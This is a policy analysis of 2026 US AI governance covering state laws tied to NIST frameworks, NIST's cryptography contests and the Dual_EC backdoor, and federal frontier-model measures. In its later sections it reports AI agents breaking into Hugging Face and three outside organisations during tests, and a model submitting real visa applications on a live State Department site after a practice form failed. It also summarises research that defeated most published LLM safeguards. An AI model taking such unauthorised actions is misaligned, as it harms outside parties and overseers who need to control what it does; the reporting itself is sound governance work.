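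Illinois law could also make federal guidance binding. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict as the state's rules on incident reporting, the reduction of catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer can then satisfy the state's rules by meeting the federal ones. Thompson Coburn adds that failing to meet a designated federal standard violates Illinois law. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes a similar arrangement in New York, but only for incident reporting.

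A developer that chose this route would have to follow the designated NIST guideline. The AI RMF is an unlikely candidate because it sets no minimum requirements, so it can hardly be as strict as a statute. The October 2026 incident practices are closer because they include notifying the government. However, Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, so the state would have to decide whether the federal practices are equivalent.

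### Who supplies the pass mark

The AI RMF has no minimum score for compliance. This causes little trouble while the framework is only advice, but once a statute gives compliance a financial value, someone other than NIST has to decide what counts as compliance.

In Texas, a judge or jury would have to decide what "substantially complies" means. Ohio's template works better with some frameworks than with others. An expert can check whether a business has put a specific SP 800-53 control in place, but NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, like the AI RMF, leaves more to each business, so this difficulty predates AI laws.

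In Illinois, an auditor will be the first to judge a frontier developer's compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first to require an independent audit of frontier developers every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. But the act requires the developer to follow its own plan, with thresholds that it chose. One developer might refuse to release a model if more than one in 1,000 attempts to get round its safeguards succeeds, while another might accept one in ten, and both could pass the audit. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how an auditor gathers evidence and stays independent, but not how often safeguards may fail.

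California deliberately left the choice of benchmark open in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider existing standards from government agencies and standards bodies when it sets its criteria, so NIST's methods could become influential. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself create liability.

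Under an earlier draft, a court would have presumed that a developer used reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final version, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. The change makes sense while there is no agreed pass mark. The presumption would have given developers an obvious reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have had to rebut it even though they had no part in choosing the test. But the change also gives developers less reason to hire a verifier.

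A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. From 2029, anyone selling an AI audit required by state law must join a public register and meet rules on independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This should make it harder to buy a favourable report, but it won't help honest auditors decide whether a failure rate such as one in 1,000 is acceptable.

A jury can decide whether a driver was careful without a number in a statute, because jurors know from experience what careful driving looks like. Few jurors know how often a frontier model should refuse a dangerous request, so they would have to rely on experts and on what other developers do. Common practice is an unreliable guide when a whole industry is careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not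 carry them.

A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by setting its own limit on failures and requiring developers to measure them by a NIST method. Legislators would then have to defend that limit in public and update it as models and tests changed. Referring to a framework spares them both tasks, which may be one reason they like it.

### New editions and withdrawn texts

Texas and Montana both refer to the latest version of a NIST text, so NIST can change what their laws mean without a vote in either state. A new edition could make the standard stricter as NIST learns more about AI, but it could also weaken it. If NIST went beyond the cuts that the AI Action Plan called for and removed the advice on bias testing from its Generative AI Profile, the Texas developer could stop those tests and, in a discrimination case, still be in compliance with the latest edition.

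It is also unclear which edition of the profile applies. Suppose the engineer's hidden instruction dates from 2026, NIST revises the profile in 2027, and the trial takes place in 2028. The Texas defence is in the present tense, and the act sets no period for adapting to a revision. A court might apply the edition in force when the developer found the violation, which would be fairer than judging its review by advice that didn't exist yet. Ohio dealt with this in 2018 by giving businesses a year to adapt to a revised framework.

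If NIST withdrew the profile without replacing it, the last edition would arguably still be the most recent. A developer could also rely on another recognised framework. Even a change of title could cause a dispute, because the Texas act gives the profile's full name, including the words "Artificial Intelligence", which federal agencies now have to replace with "Super Intelligence" in new documents. A retitled edition would probably still count, but a careful company would keep using a second framework until a court confirmed it.

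The larger legal question is whether a legislature may adopt future editions of a framework before they are written. State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and courts differ on how much of it the legislature can hand over. Adopting an existing federal document is usually safe, because legislators could read it before they voted. Adopting every future edition is riskier, especially if the law punishes people for not following them. Courts sometimes uphold such a law by reading it to mean the edition that existed when the legislature passed it. That protects the legislature's role, but it can leave companies following an outdated text.

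The Texas and Montana laws are probably safe from this objection. A Texas company does not have to use NIST's profile, and a Montana operator only has to consider a framework and can choose which one. A law that fined companies for departing from NIST's latest edition, or that relied only on a private body's future standards, would be much more vulnerable to it. In a 1997 case about a programme to control a cotton pest, the Texas Supreme Court applied a stricter test to power delegated to private bodies than to public ones. State laws that accept ISO standards alongside NIST's reduce the problem by leaving companies a choice.

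### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws through Congress, the courts and the threat of withholding money. A moratorium on state AI regulation was pending in Congress when Texas adopted its act in June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

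President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm considers the New York and California frontier laws possible targets. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A voluntary NIST framework is a weak basis for claiming such a conflict.

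The administration did not need a final judgment in Colorado, because the legislature replaced the 2024 act within weeks of the stay. The dispute ended without a ruling on whether a state may reward companies for following the AI RMF. Concern about federal funding may also influence states before any court rules. In a signing statement reproduced in the Texas Legislature's copy of the state's act, Governor Greg Abbott said he would instruct state agencies to do what was necessary to protect their federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules.

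Illinois has offered to accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but a federal law could still forbid the state's requirements. The effect on NIST's framework would depend on how Congress worded the ban. A law that cancelled only state AI statutes would remove the Texas defence and the disclosure duties, but might leave ordinary negligence law in place. In a negligence case, either side could still offer the AI RMF as evidence of what a careful company does, and the jury would decide how much it proved.

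## Cryptography, where NIST sets the standard itself

In cryptography, NIST chooses encryption methods through public contests, decides the final text of the standard and sends it to the Commerce Secretary, who can make it binding on federal agencies as a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). Private companies around the world use the same methods, mostly by choice. Several conditions make this system possible. In AI, they hold fairly well for protecting model weights from theft, partly for test methods, and poorly for limits on dangerous capabilities.

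### Who makes a FIPS binding

Two statutes divide the work of setting these standards. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, 15 U.S.C. 278g-3, requires NIST to develop standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for the information systems that federal agencies use or that others run for them. NIST must consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and let the public comment. It then sends each standard to the Commerce Secretary and recommends how far to make it compulsory. Because Congress ordered this work directly, the general preference for consensus standards has not kept NIST from setting cryptographic standards.

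The second statute, 40 U.S.C. 11331, requires the Secretary to make minimum security requirements binding, along with any other standards that must be binding for the security or efficiency of federal systems. The Secretary has six months to decide on a proposed standard. The President can reject or change it, but cannot delegate that power. An agency may set stricter requirements for itself, but not weaker ones. The current text has no equivalent of an older clause that let the Secretary grant waivers.

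A FIPS binds agencies and the contractors that run systems for them, but not banks or hospitals, and it does not apply to national security systems. Congress also barred NIST from requiring specific products, so when NIST specifies an encryption method, any company can build and sell products that use it.

### How the AES contest worked

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Cryptographers normally publish the scrambling method and keep only the key secret, because a method built into millions of products will not stay secret for long. NIST could therefore invite anyone to propose a method and everyone else to attack it. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, describe how NIST, where they worked, did this:

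1. **Criteria.** NIST announced the project in January 1997 and held a public workshop on the criteria that April. Security came first, ahead of cost and flexibility. The formal call in September required that anyone in the world be able to use the method without paying royalties.
2. **Entries.** In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates from companies and universities in 12 countries.
3. **First round.** Cryptographers analysed the candidates and met in March 1999 to discuss the results. In August NIST chose five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.
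4. **Second round.** Researchers submitted 37 papers for a conference in April 2000, and NIST received 136 sets of comments. NIST tested the finalists' speed itself, and the NSA simulated how they would run in hardware.
5. **Decision.** A team of NIST security staff chose Rijndael, the work of Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, two cryptographers in Belgium.
6. **Standard.** NIST published a draft for comment in February 2001 and announced the final standard, FIPS 197, that December, according to a copy of NIST's project page.

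The contest still required judgement. The team considered scoring each finalist numerically, but decided that many criteria were too subjective and that people would dispute the scores. It also had to decide whether to standardise one method or several. Most people at the April conference wanted one, and NIST agreed, partly because several methods would raise costs and make it harder for products to work together.

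The outsiders supplied most of the evidence but had no vote. IBM had entered MARS and RSA Laboratories had entered RC6, but neither could block a rival's design, as a large company might hope to do on a standards committee. People accepted the result anyway, probably because they could read the attacks and NIST's reasons for its choice.

### The post-quantum contest

AES is symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over the internet and lets a person sign a document so that others can detect forgery. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use. No such machine exists yet, but someone can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them later if one is built.

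NIST asked for replacements in 2016. It received 82 algorithms from groups in 25 countries, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). In August 2023 it published three drafts in the Federal Register, and NIST's *Request for Comments on Draft FIPS-203, Draft FIPS-204, and Draft FIPS-205* (2023) explained that it would revise them after public comment and then propose them to the Commerce Secretary. The contest has since produced three finished standards and several unfinished ones:

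| Standard or candidate | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 (ML-KEM) | Agreeing on a key | Published August 2024 |
| FIPS 204 (ML-DSA) | Signatures | Published August 2024 |
| FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA) | Signatures based on different mathematics | Published August 2024 |
| FIPS 206 (FN-DSA) | Smaller signatures | Still in development in June 2026 |
| HQC | Backup for FIPS 203 | Chosen March 2025, with a final standard planned for 2027 |
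| Further signature methods | Smaller or more varied signatures | Eight candidates left in a third round |

The delay to FIPS 206 shows that NIST does not fully control the timing of its own standards. NIST submitted the draft for approval on 28 August 2025, according to *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST* (Kelly, 2025). Ten months later, NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page it keeps up to date, still listed the standard as in development. The six-month limit on the Secretary's decision probably doesn't apply, because this was a draft for public comment and not yet a proposed final standard.

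The search for further signature methods produced a good example of public attack in July 2026. Smith's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (2026) reported that NIST had advanced nine candidates in May, including one called HAWK, to a round that should last about two years. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, then used an AI model to find a much better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

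The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size to restore the lost security, but HAWK's main advantage was its small size. They withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

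Nobody had to recall a product, because HAWK was only a candidate. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke an earlier candidate, SIKE. NIST asks for such attacks and says they have helped it choose between designs and correct mistakes in the ones it keeps.

Adoption takes longer than the contest, and NIST says that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. In October 2026 NIST published a schedule under which it will discourage the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the White House has set earlier deadlines for the most sensitive civilian systems: the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures.

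### Checking the products

A sound encryption method does not help if a product uses it badly. Agencies that encrypt sensitive information must therefore use modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, that have passed checks under another standard, FIPS 140-3. NIST runs the checks with a Canadian agency. The manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends in its report, pays NIST's fee, and waits for a government reviewer, who may send back questions before approving a certificate.

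Most of the wait can come before anyone reads the report. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a site that tracks NIST's public list, shows that one Intel module took 341 days to reach the final stage, including 250 days waiting for review to begin. An Amazon module took 377 days, including 329 days waiting. These are only two cases, but their total times are close to the 348-day average that NIST found in early 2026. These times exclude the laboratory stage. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months, although Keyfactor sells security products and has an interest in telling customers to start early.

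The queue has been worse. In roughly the first two years of reviews under the new standard, NIST completed only 19 modules, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In 2024 it began offering interim certificates after a lighter review. These certificates are valid for two years instead of five and carry less assurance, as the testing laboratory atsec points out. In September 2025, 236 modules were still on the list, with perhaps 15 people to handle them, by the estimate of Lawlor (2025) of Lightship Security, another testing laboratory.

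Companies put up with this because they want federal customers. Since late September 2026, a module has generally needed a FIPS 140-3 certificate to qualify for new federal purchases.

### The Dual_EC failure

NIST's worst known failure in cryptography came from a guideline it published in 2006, not from a contest. The guideline gave four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make keys that nobody can guess. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others, and researchers soon found that its output was slightly biased.

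More seriously, it could hide a back door. The method uses two published points, P and Q, on a curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to make the next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could take the part of sQ visible in the output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply each candidate by d. Since d × sQ = sP, the correct candidate gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all future output, including other people's keys.

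Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had such a number, and nobody has publicly proved it since. NIST left the method in its guideline. In September 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had tried to weaken encryption standards, and *The New York Times* pointed to this one. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using it. NIST dropped the method from a new draft in April 2014 and completed the withdrawal in 2015.

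The usual safeguards did not work. NIST had taken public comments, and the 2007 warning was also public. The International Organization for Standardization had adopted the same generator in 2005, so a consensus process had not caught the problem either. Laboratories approved products that contained it because their job was to check whether a product followed the specification. They did not always do that well, since the generator in one approved version of OpenSSL, a widely used software library, turned out not to work at all.

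NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts to review what had happened, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. In their July 2014 reports, they urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process for developing cryptographic standards, with commitments to transparency, balance and technical merit.

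The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, which is reasonable, since the NSA knows a great deal about breaking codes. But NIST can only reject bad advice if it has people who can recognise it, and the staff losses of 2025 hit the division that does this work. NIST similarly depends on developers and intelligence agencies that know more than it does for its work on AI.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

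Five conditions help explain why NIST can set cryptographic standards. The table applies them to three things an AI standard might cover: how to test a system, how to stop people stealing a model's weights, and how much dangerous ability a model may have.

| Condition | Test methods | Securing weights | Limits on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise goal | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Public attack by outsiders | Mostly, if the test questions stay secret | Partly | Partly |
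| Stable object | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Captive federal customer | Yes, for what agencies buy | Only for systems run for agencies | Hardly |
| Wide private adoption | Plausible | Plausible | Unlikely without a law |

Cryptographers can usually say how badly an attack damages a design. Straznickas and Weis calculate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026) that their attack reduces the work needed to break the middle version of HAWK from 2^150 operations to 2^108. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends on who uses a model and for what. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster.

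That argument counts heavily against a general limit on capabilities, but much less against a standard test for a particular task. NIST could define exactly what counts as an AI travel agent opening a private file. Securing weights also has a clear goal, which is to stop anyone from copying them without permission. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. These levels are useful, although nobody can calculate the bribe an engineer would accept as exactly as the computation needed to attack a cipher.

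**Public attack.** Some AI researchers have deliberately copied this practice from cryptography. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues urged people who test defences for AI models to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. Using this approach in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against misuse and hijacking of language models, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

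A contest for AI safeguards could therefore expose bad designs before anyone relied on them, but it might end without a winner. NIST was able to standardise AES because at least one candidate survived, and it would have little to publish if every AI safeguard failed.

Some AI tests are also hard to open to outsiders. A published set of questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass it. The classified benchmarks the government is preparing avoid both problems, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. NIST could publish the method and keep the questions secret, as it does when it tests models on withheld data.

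Claimed attacks are also harder to check in AI than in cryptography. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, notes in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. Testing directly whether an AI model helps people build a weapon would be irresponsible, so researchers use safer substitutes and argue about how much the results prove.

AES has not changed since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks are evidence that it is secure. Anthropic used its model to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of at least 10. Even that attack would need 2^89 operations, and an attacker would first have to get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. Frontier models change too often to build up a similar record of failed attacks. If certifying an AI model took 348 days, its developer might replace it before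 the certificate arrived.

Test methods last longer than models, but they lose value as models improve or are trained on the test questions. Model weights are easier to write standards for because they are files on computers, and many of the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's security catalogue, already apply to them.

Cryptography itself may become less stable as AI improves. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a set of tests that academic researchers and Anthropic built to measure how well models break ciphers. Green thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is choosing new public-key methods anyway and can still drop the weak ones.

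Agencies have to buy approved encryption modules, so manufacturers have a reason to wait for approval. A binding test for AI products could work the same way. But a FIPS for protecting model weights could probably cover only some of the servers that hold them. It could apply to those on which a developer runs a model for an agency, but probably not to those on which it serves other customers or trains its next model. A thief needs only one copy, so a strict rule for the federal servers would achieve little if the same weights were poorly protected elsewhere.

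Companies widely adopted AES partly because it is free, it protects their own data, and two computers have to use the same method to exchange messages. The same reasons apply to the post-quantum standards. By mid-2026, most of the internet company Cloudflare's traffic used ML-KEM, one of those standards, according to its *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. Cloudflare aims to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, six years before the government's general target.

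An AI developer has a similar interest in protecting its weights, which are valuable property. It may still spend too little on security, because others would bear some of the harm if a thief used the model in an attack. Common test methods could also spread, since buyers want scores they can compare. Developers have no similar incentive to adopt limits on dangerous capabilities, because these may reduce their sales while most of the benefit goes to others.

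### A binding federal standard for AI

Congress has already applied this approach to one kind of AI. Since 2022, the law on NIST's computer standards has required the institute to develop performance standards and guidelines for high-risk biometric identification systems, including facial recognition. The rest of the law refers to "information systems", a term that seems broad enough to include other AI that agencies use.

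The Commerce Secretary could therefore probably issue a binding FIPS on AI agents in civilian agencies without a new law. NIST would develop a test of whether an AI travel agent stays within its permissions, take public comments and recommend a maximum number of violations. Agencies would then have to apply the test, whereas today NIST's tests are optional. NIST would have to allow alternatives that give equivalent protection, and it would need a good reason to pass over any suitable consensus standard that existed by then.

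The same power is poorly suited to other frontier risks. The Secretary may make standards binding to improve the security or efficiency of federal systems. Whether an AI agent opens private files clearly affects the security of an agency's system, but whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a biological weapon mostly does not. Even if a model failed the federal test, its developer could still sell it to anyone outside the government.

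## How the United States handled frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the federal government handled the most capable AI models through voluntary testing agreements, a partly classified security procedure, a one-page pledge by six companies and a White House task force. None of these is a voluntary consensus standard. NIST tests models under the agreements and helped write guidance on incidents, but the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the security procedure covers. NIST has no stated role in the pledge, and the task force's named leaders include no NIST officials.

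### NIST's testing agreements

NIST's AI centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let the centre test a model before and after its release and do research with the developer. They also allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This is useful for weapons-related tests, because a government expert may need to compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer is not allowed to see.

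The centre often tests versions of a model with fewer safeguards or none, because a finished model might refuse to help someone break into a bank, and the testers would then learn little about whether it could. They would need a separate test with the safeguards on to measure how well the public version resists misuse.

NIST announced that the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, without naming the models or giving results. The total may include several evaluations of the same model, and it does not show what the government learned from them.

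### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model only to selected partners at first. Mythos was good at finding software flaws, and the partners could use it to strengthen their defences before its wider release. Concern about the model led the White House to draft an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House abruptly postponed a late May signing after officials had already invited company executives. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* relays reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the president, had warned Trump that the order would slow innovation. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies wanted 14 days, and the order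 Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. A developer that chose to take part would go through four steps:

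1. It asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark and a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

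Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. If a developer then gave its partners two months with the model, the government could see it about three months before the public did.

Trump required the three agencies to consult NIST, through the Commerce Secretary, on the benchmark and the framework. The May draft had named NIST's director without mentioning the Secretary. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, treats this change as one of two notable ones, though it may make little practical difference because the Secretary already holds NIST's powers by statute. More significantly, the order does not list NIST's director among the several officials whom the NSA's director must consult in the second step, before deciding whether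 a particular model is covered.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold. Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, rather than what an agent does without being asked. An AI travel agent could open employees' private files without permission even if its underlying model were too weak at hacking to be covered.

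Trump barred officials from reading this part of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, a developer can therefore refuse to submit its model and still release it. But agencies keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that month.

NIST's centre signed three agreements for pre-deployment evaluations the month before the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks these agreements when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". The order's new elements were a formal role for the security agencies and a label with a threshold.

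### What the 60-day deadline produced

At the start of July, the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week, but the talks produced no published standard and appear to have led instead to the framework that the June order required.

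The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to release it. An official told reporters that the text was not classified, although the benchmark and the threshold were. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those companies still had not seen the details of the finished framework just before officials presented it on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

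The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. Officials had told companies to expect a public event later in August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework also expressly excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, once they have been released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

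There is a practical case for leaving open models out of early review. Some of the most advanced are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and their developers have little reason to seek the American government's approval. NIST can also test any open model once it is available. But early review is arguably most useful for open models, because a developer can shut off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open one.

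Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, had complained in June that a voluntary scheme was too weak and that the government needed power to block dangerous releases.

Thierer's description would be right if developers could not safely release a model without the government's agreement. No public evidence shows that the framework works this way, and the order gives the government access to models but no veto over them. But a company that has just watched officials force a competitor's models offline might not feel free to refuse. The framework's secrecy makes this harder to judge. It also weakens the framework as a voluntary arrangement, because a small developer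 that officials never briefed cannot easily decide whether to take part.

### The White House Accord

While OpenAI was testing its agents in July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

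- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' and the internal team's reports.

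This resembles how a listed company handles its accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the results and a board committee supervises. But the outside firm has detailed accounting rules to apply. The Accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but has no shared rule for deciding whether they are strict enough.

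Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). It has no legal force, so the government could not sue a company simply for breaking it. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company might be at risk if it falsely claimed to keep the Accord, for example by advertising an outside audit it had never commissioned.

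The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but they set no date or condition for supporting such a law.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and its board committee "will aim" to meet and review compliance.

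The dates make the pledge easier to check, because a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But an auditor hired at the end of December may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The word "internal" also suggests that each company will write its own standards, so a lenient company and a strict one could both pass, as with the Illinois audits.

### The Super Intelligence Force

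On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* also lists as members Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

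The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in mid-October that the Force had begun work, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027.

Its first test came within days of the announcement, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one after the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

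The Force responded that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A task force's statement cannot create a legal duty, but part of the Force's job is to examine how the government can use its existing authority to address incidents.

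In mid-October the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary incident practices. Hoefer, who works for the consultancy Monument Advocacy, argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. NIST could help by defining what an incident report should contain, so that officials could compare reports across companies, but the Force has not publicly given it that job.

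Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. The task force focuses mainly on foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, and less on models that misbehave during a developer's own tests. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

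NIST's centre had meanwhile become less visible. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre both, while critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings.

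### What kind of instrument each one is

| Instrument | Kind | Who controls the content | NIST's part | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Agreement | NIST's centre and each developer | Runs the tests | It need not sign one |
| Cyber benchmark and "covered" label | Security procedure | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA on the benchmark | Consulted on the benchmark | It need not submit a model |
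| August framework | Security procedure, which developers may join | The White House and the security agencies | Consulted on the design | It can stay out |
| October incident practices | Guideline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Joint author | Nothing, unless another rule adopts them |
| White House Accord | Pledge | The six companies and the White House | None stated | No legal penalty for breaking the pledge itself |
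| Incident reporting to the Force | Security procedure, unfinished | The Force | None stated | No penalty announced |

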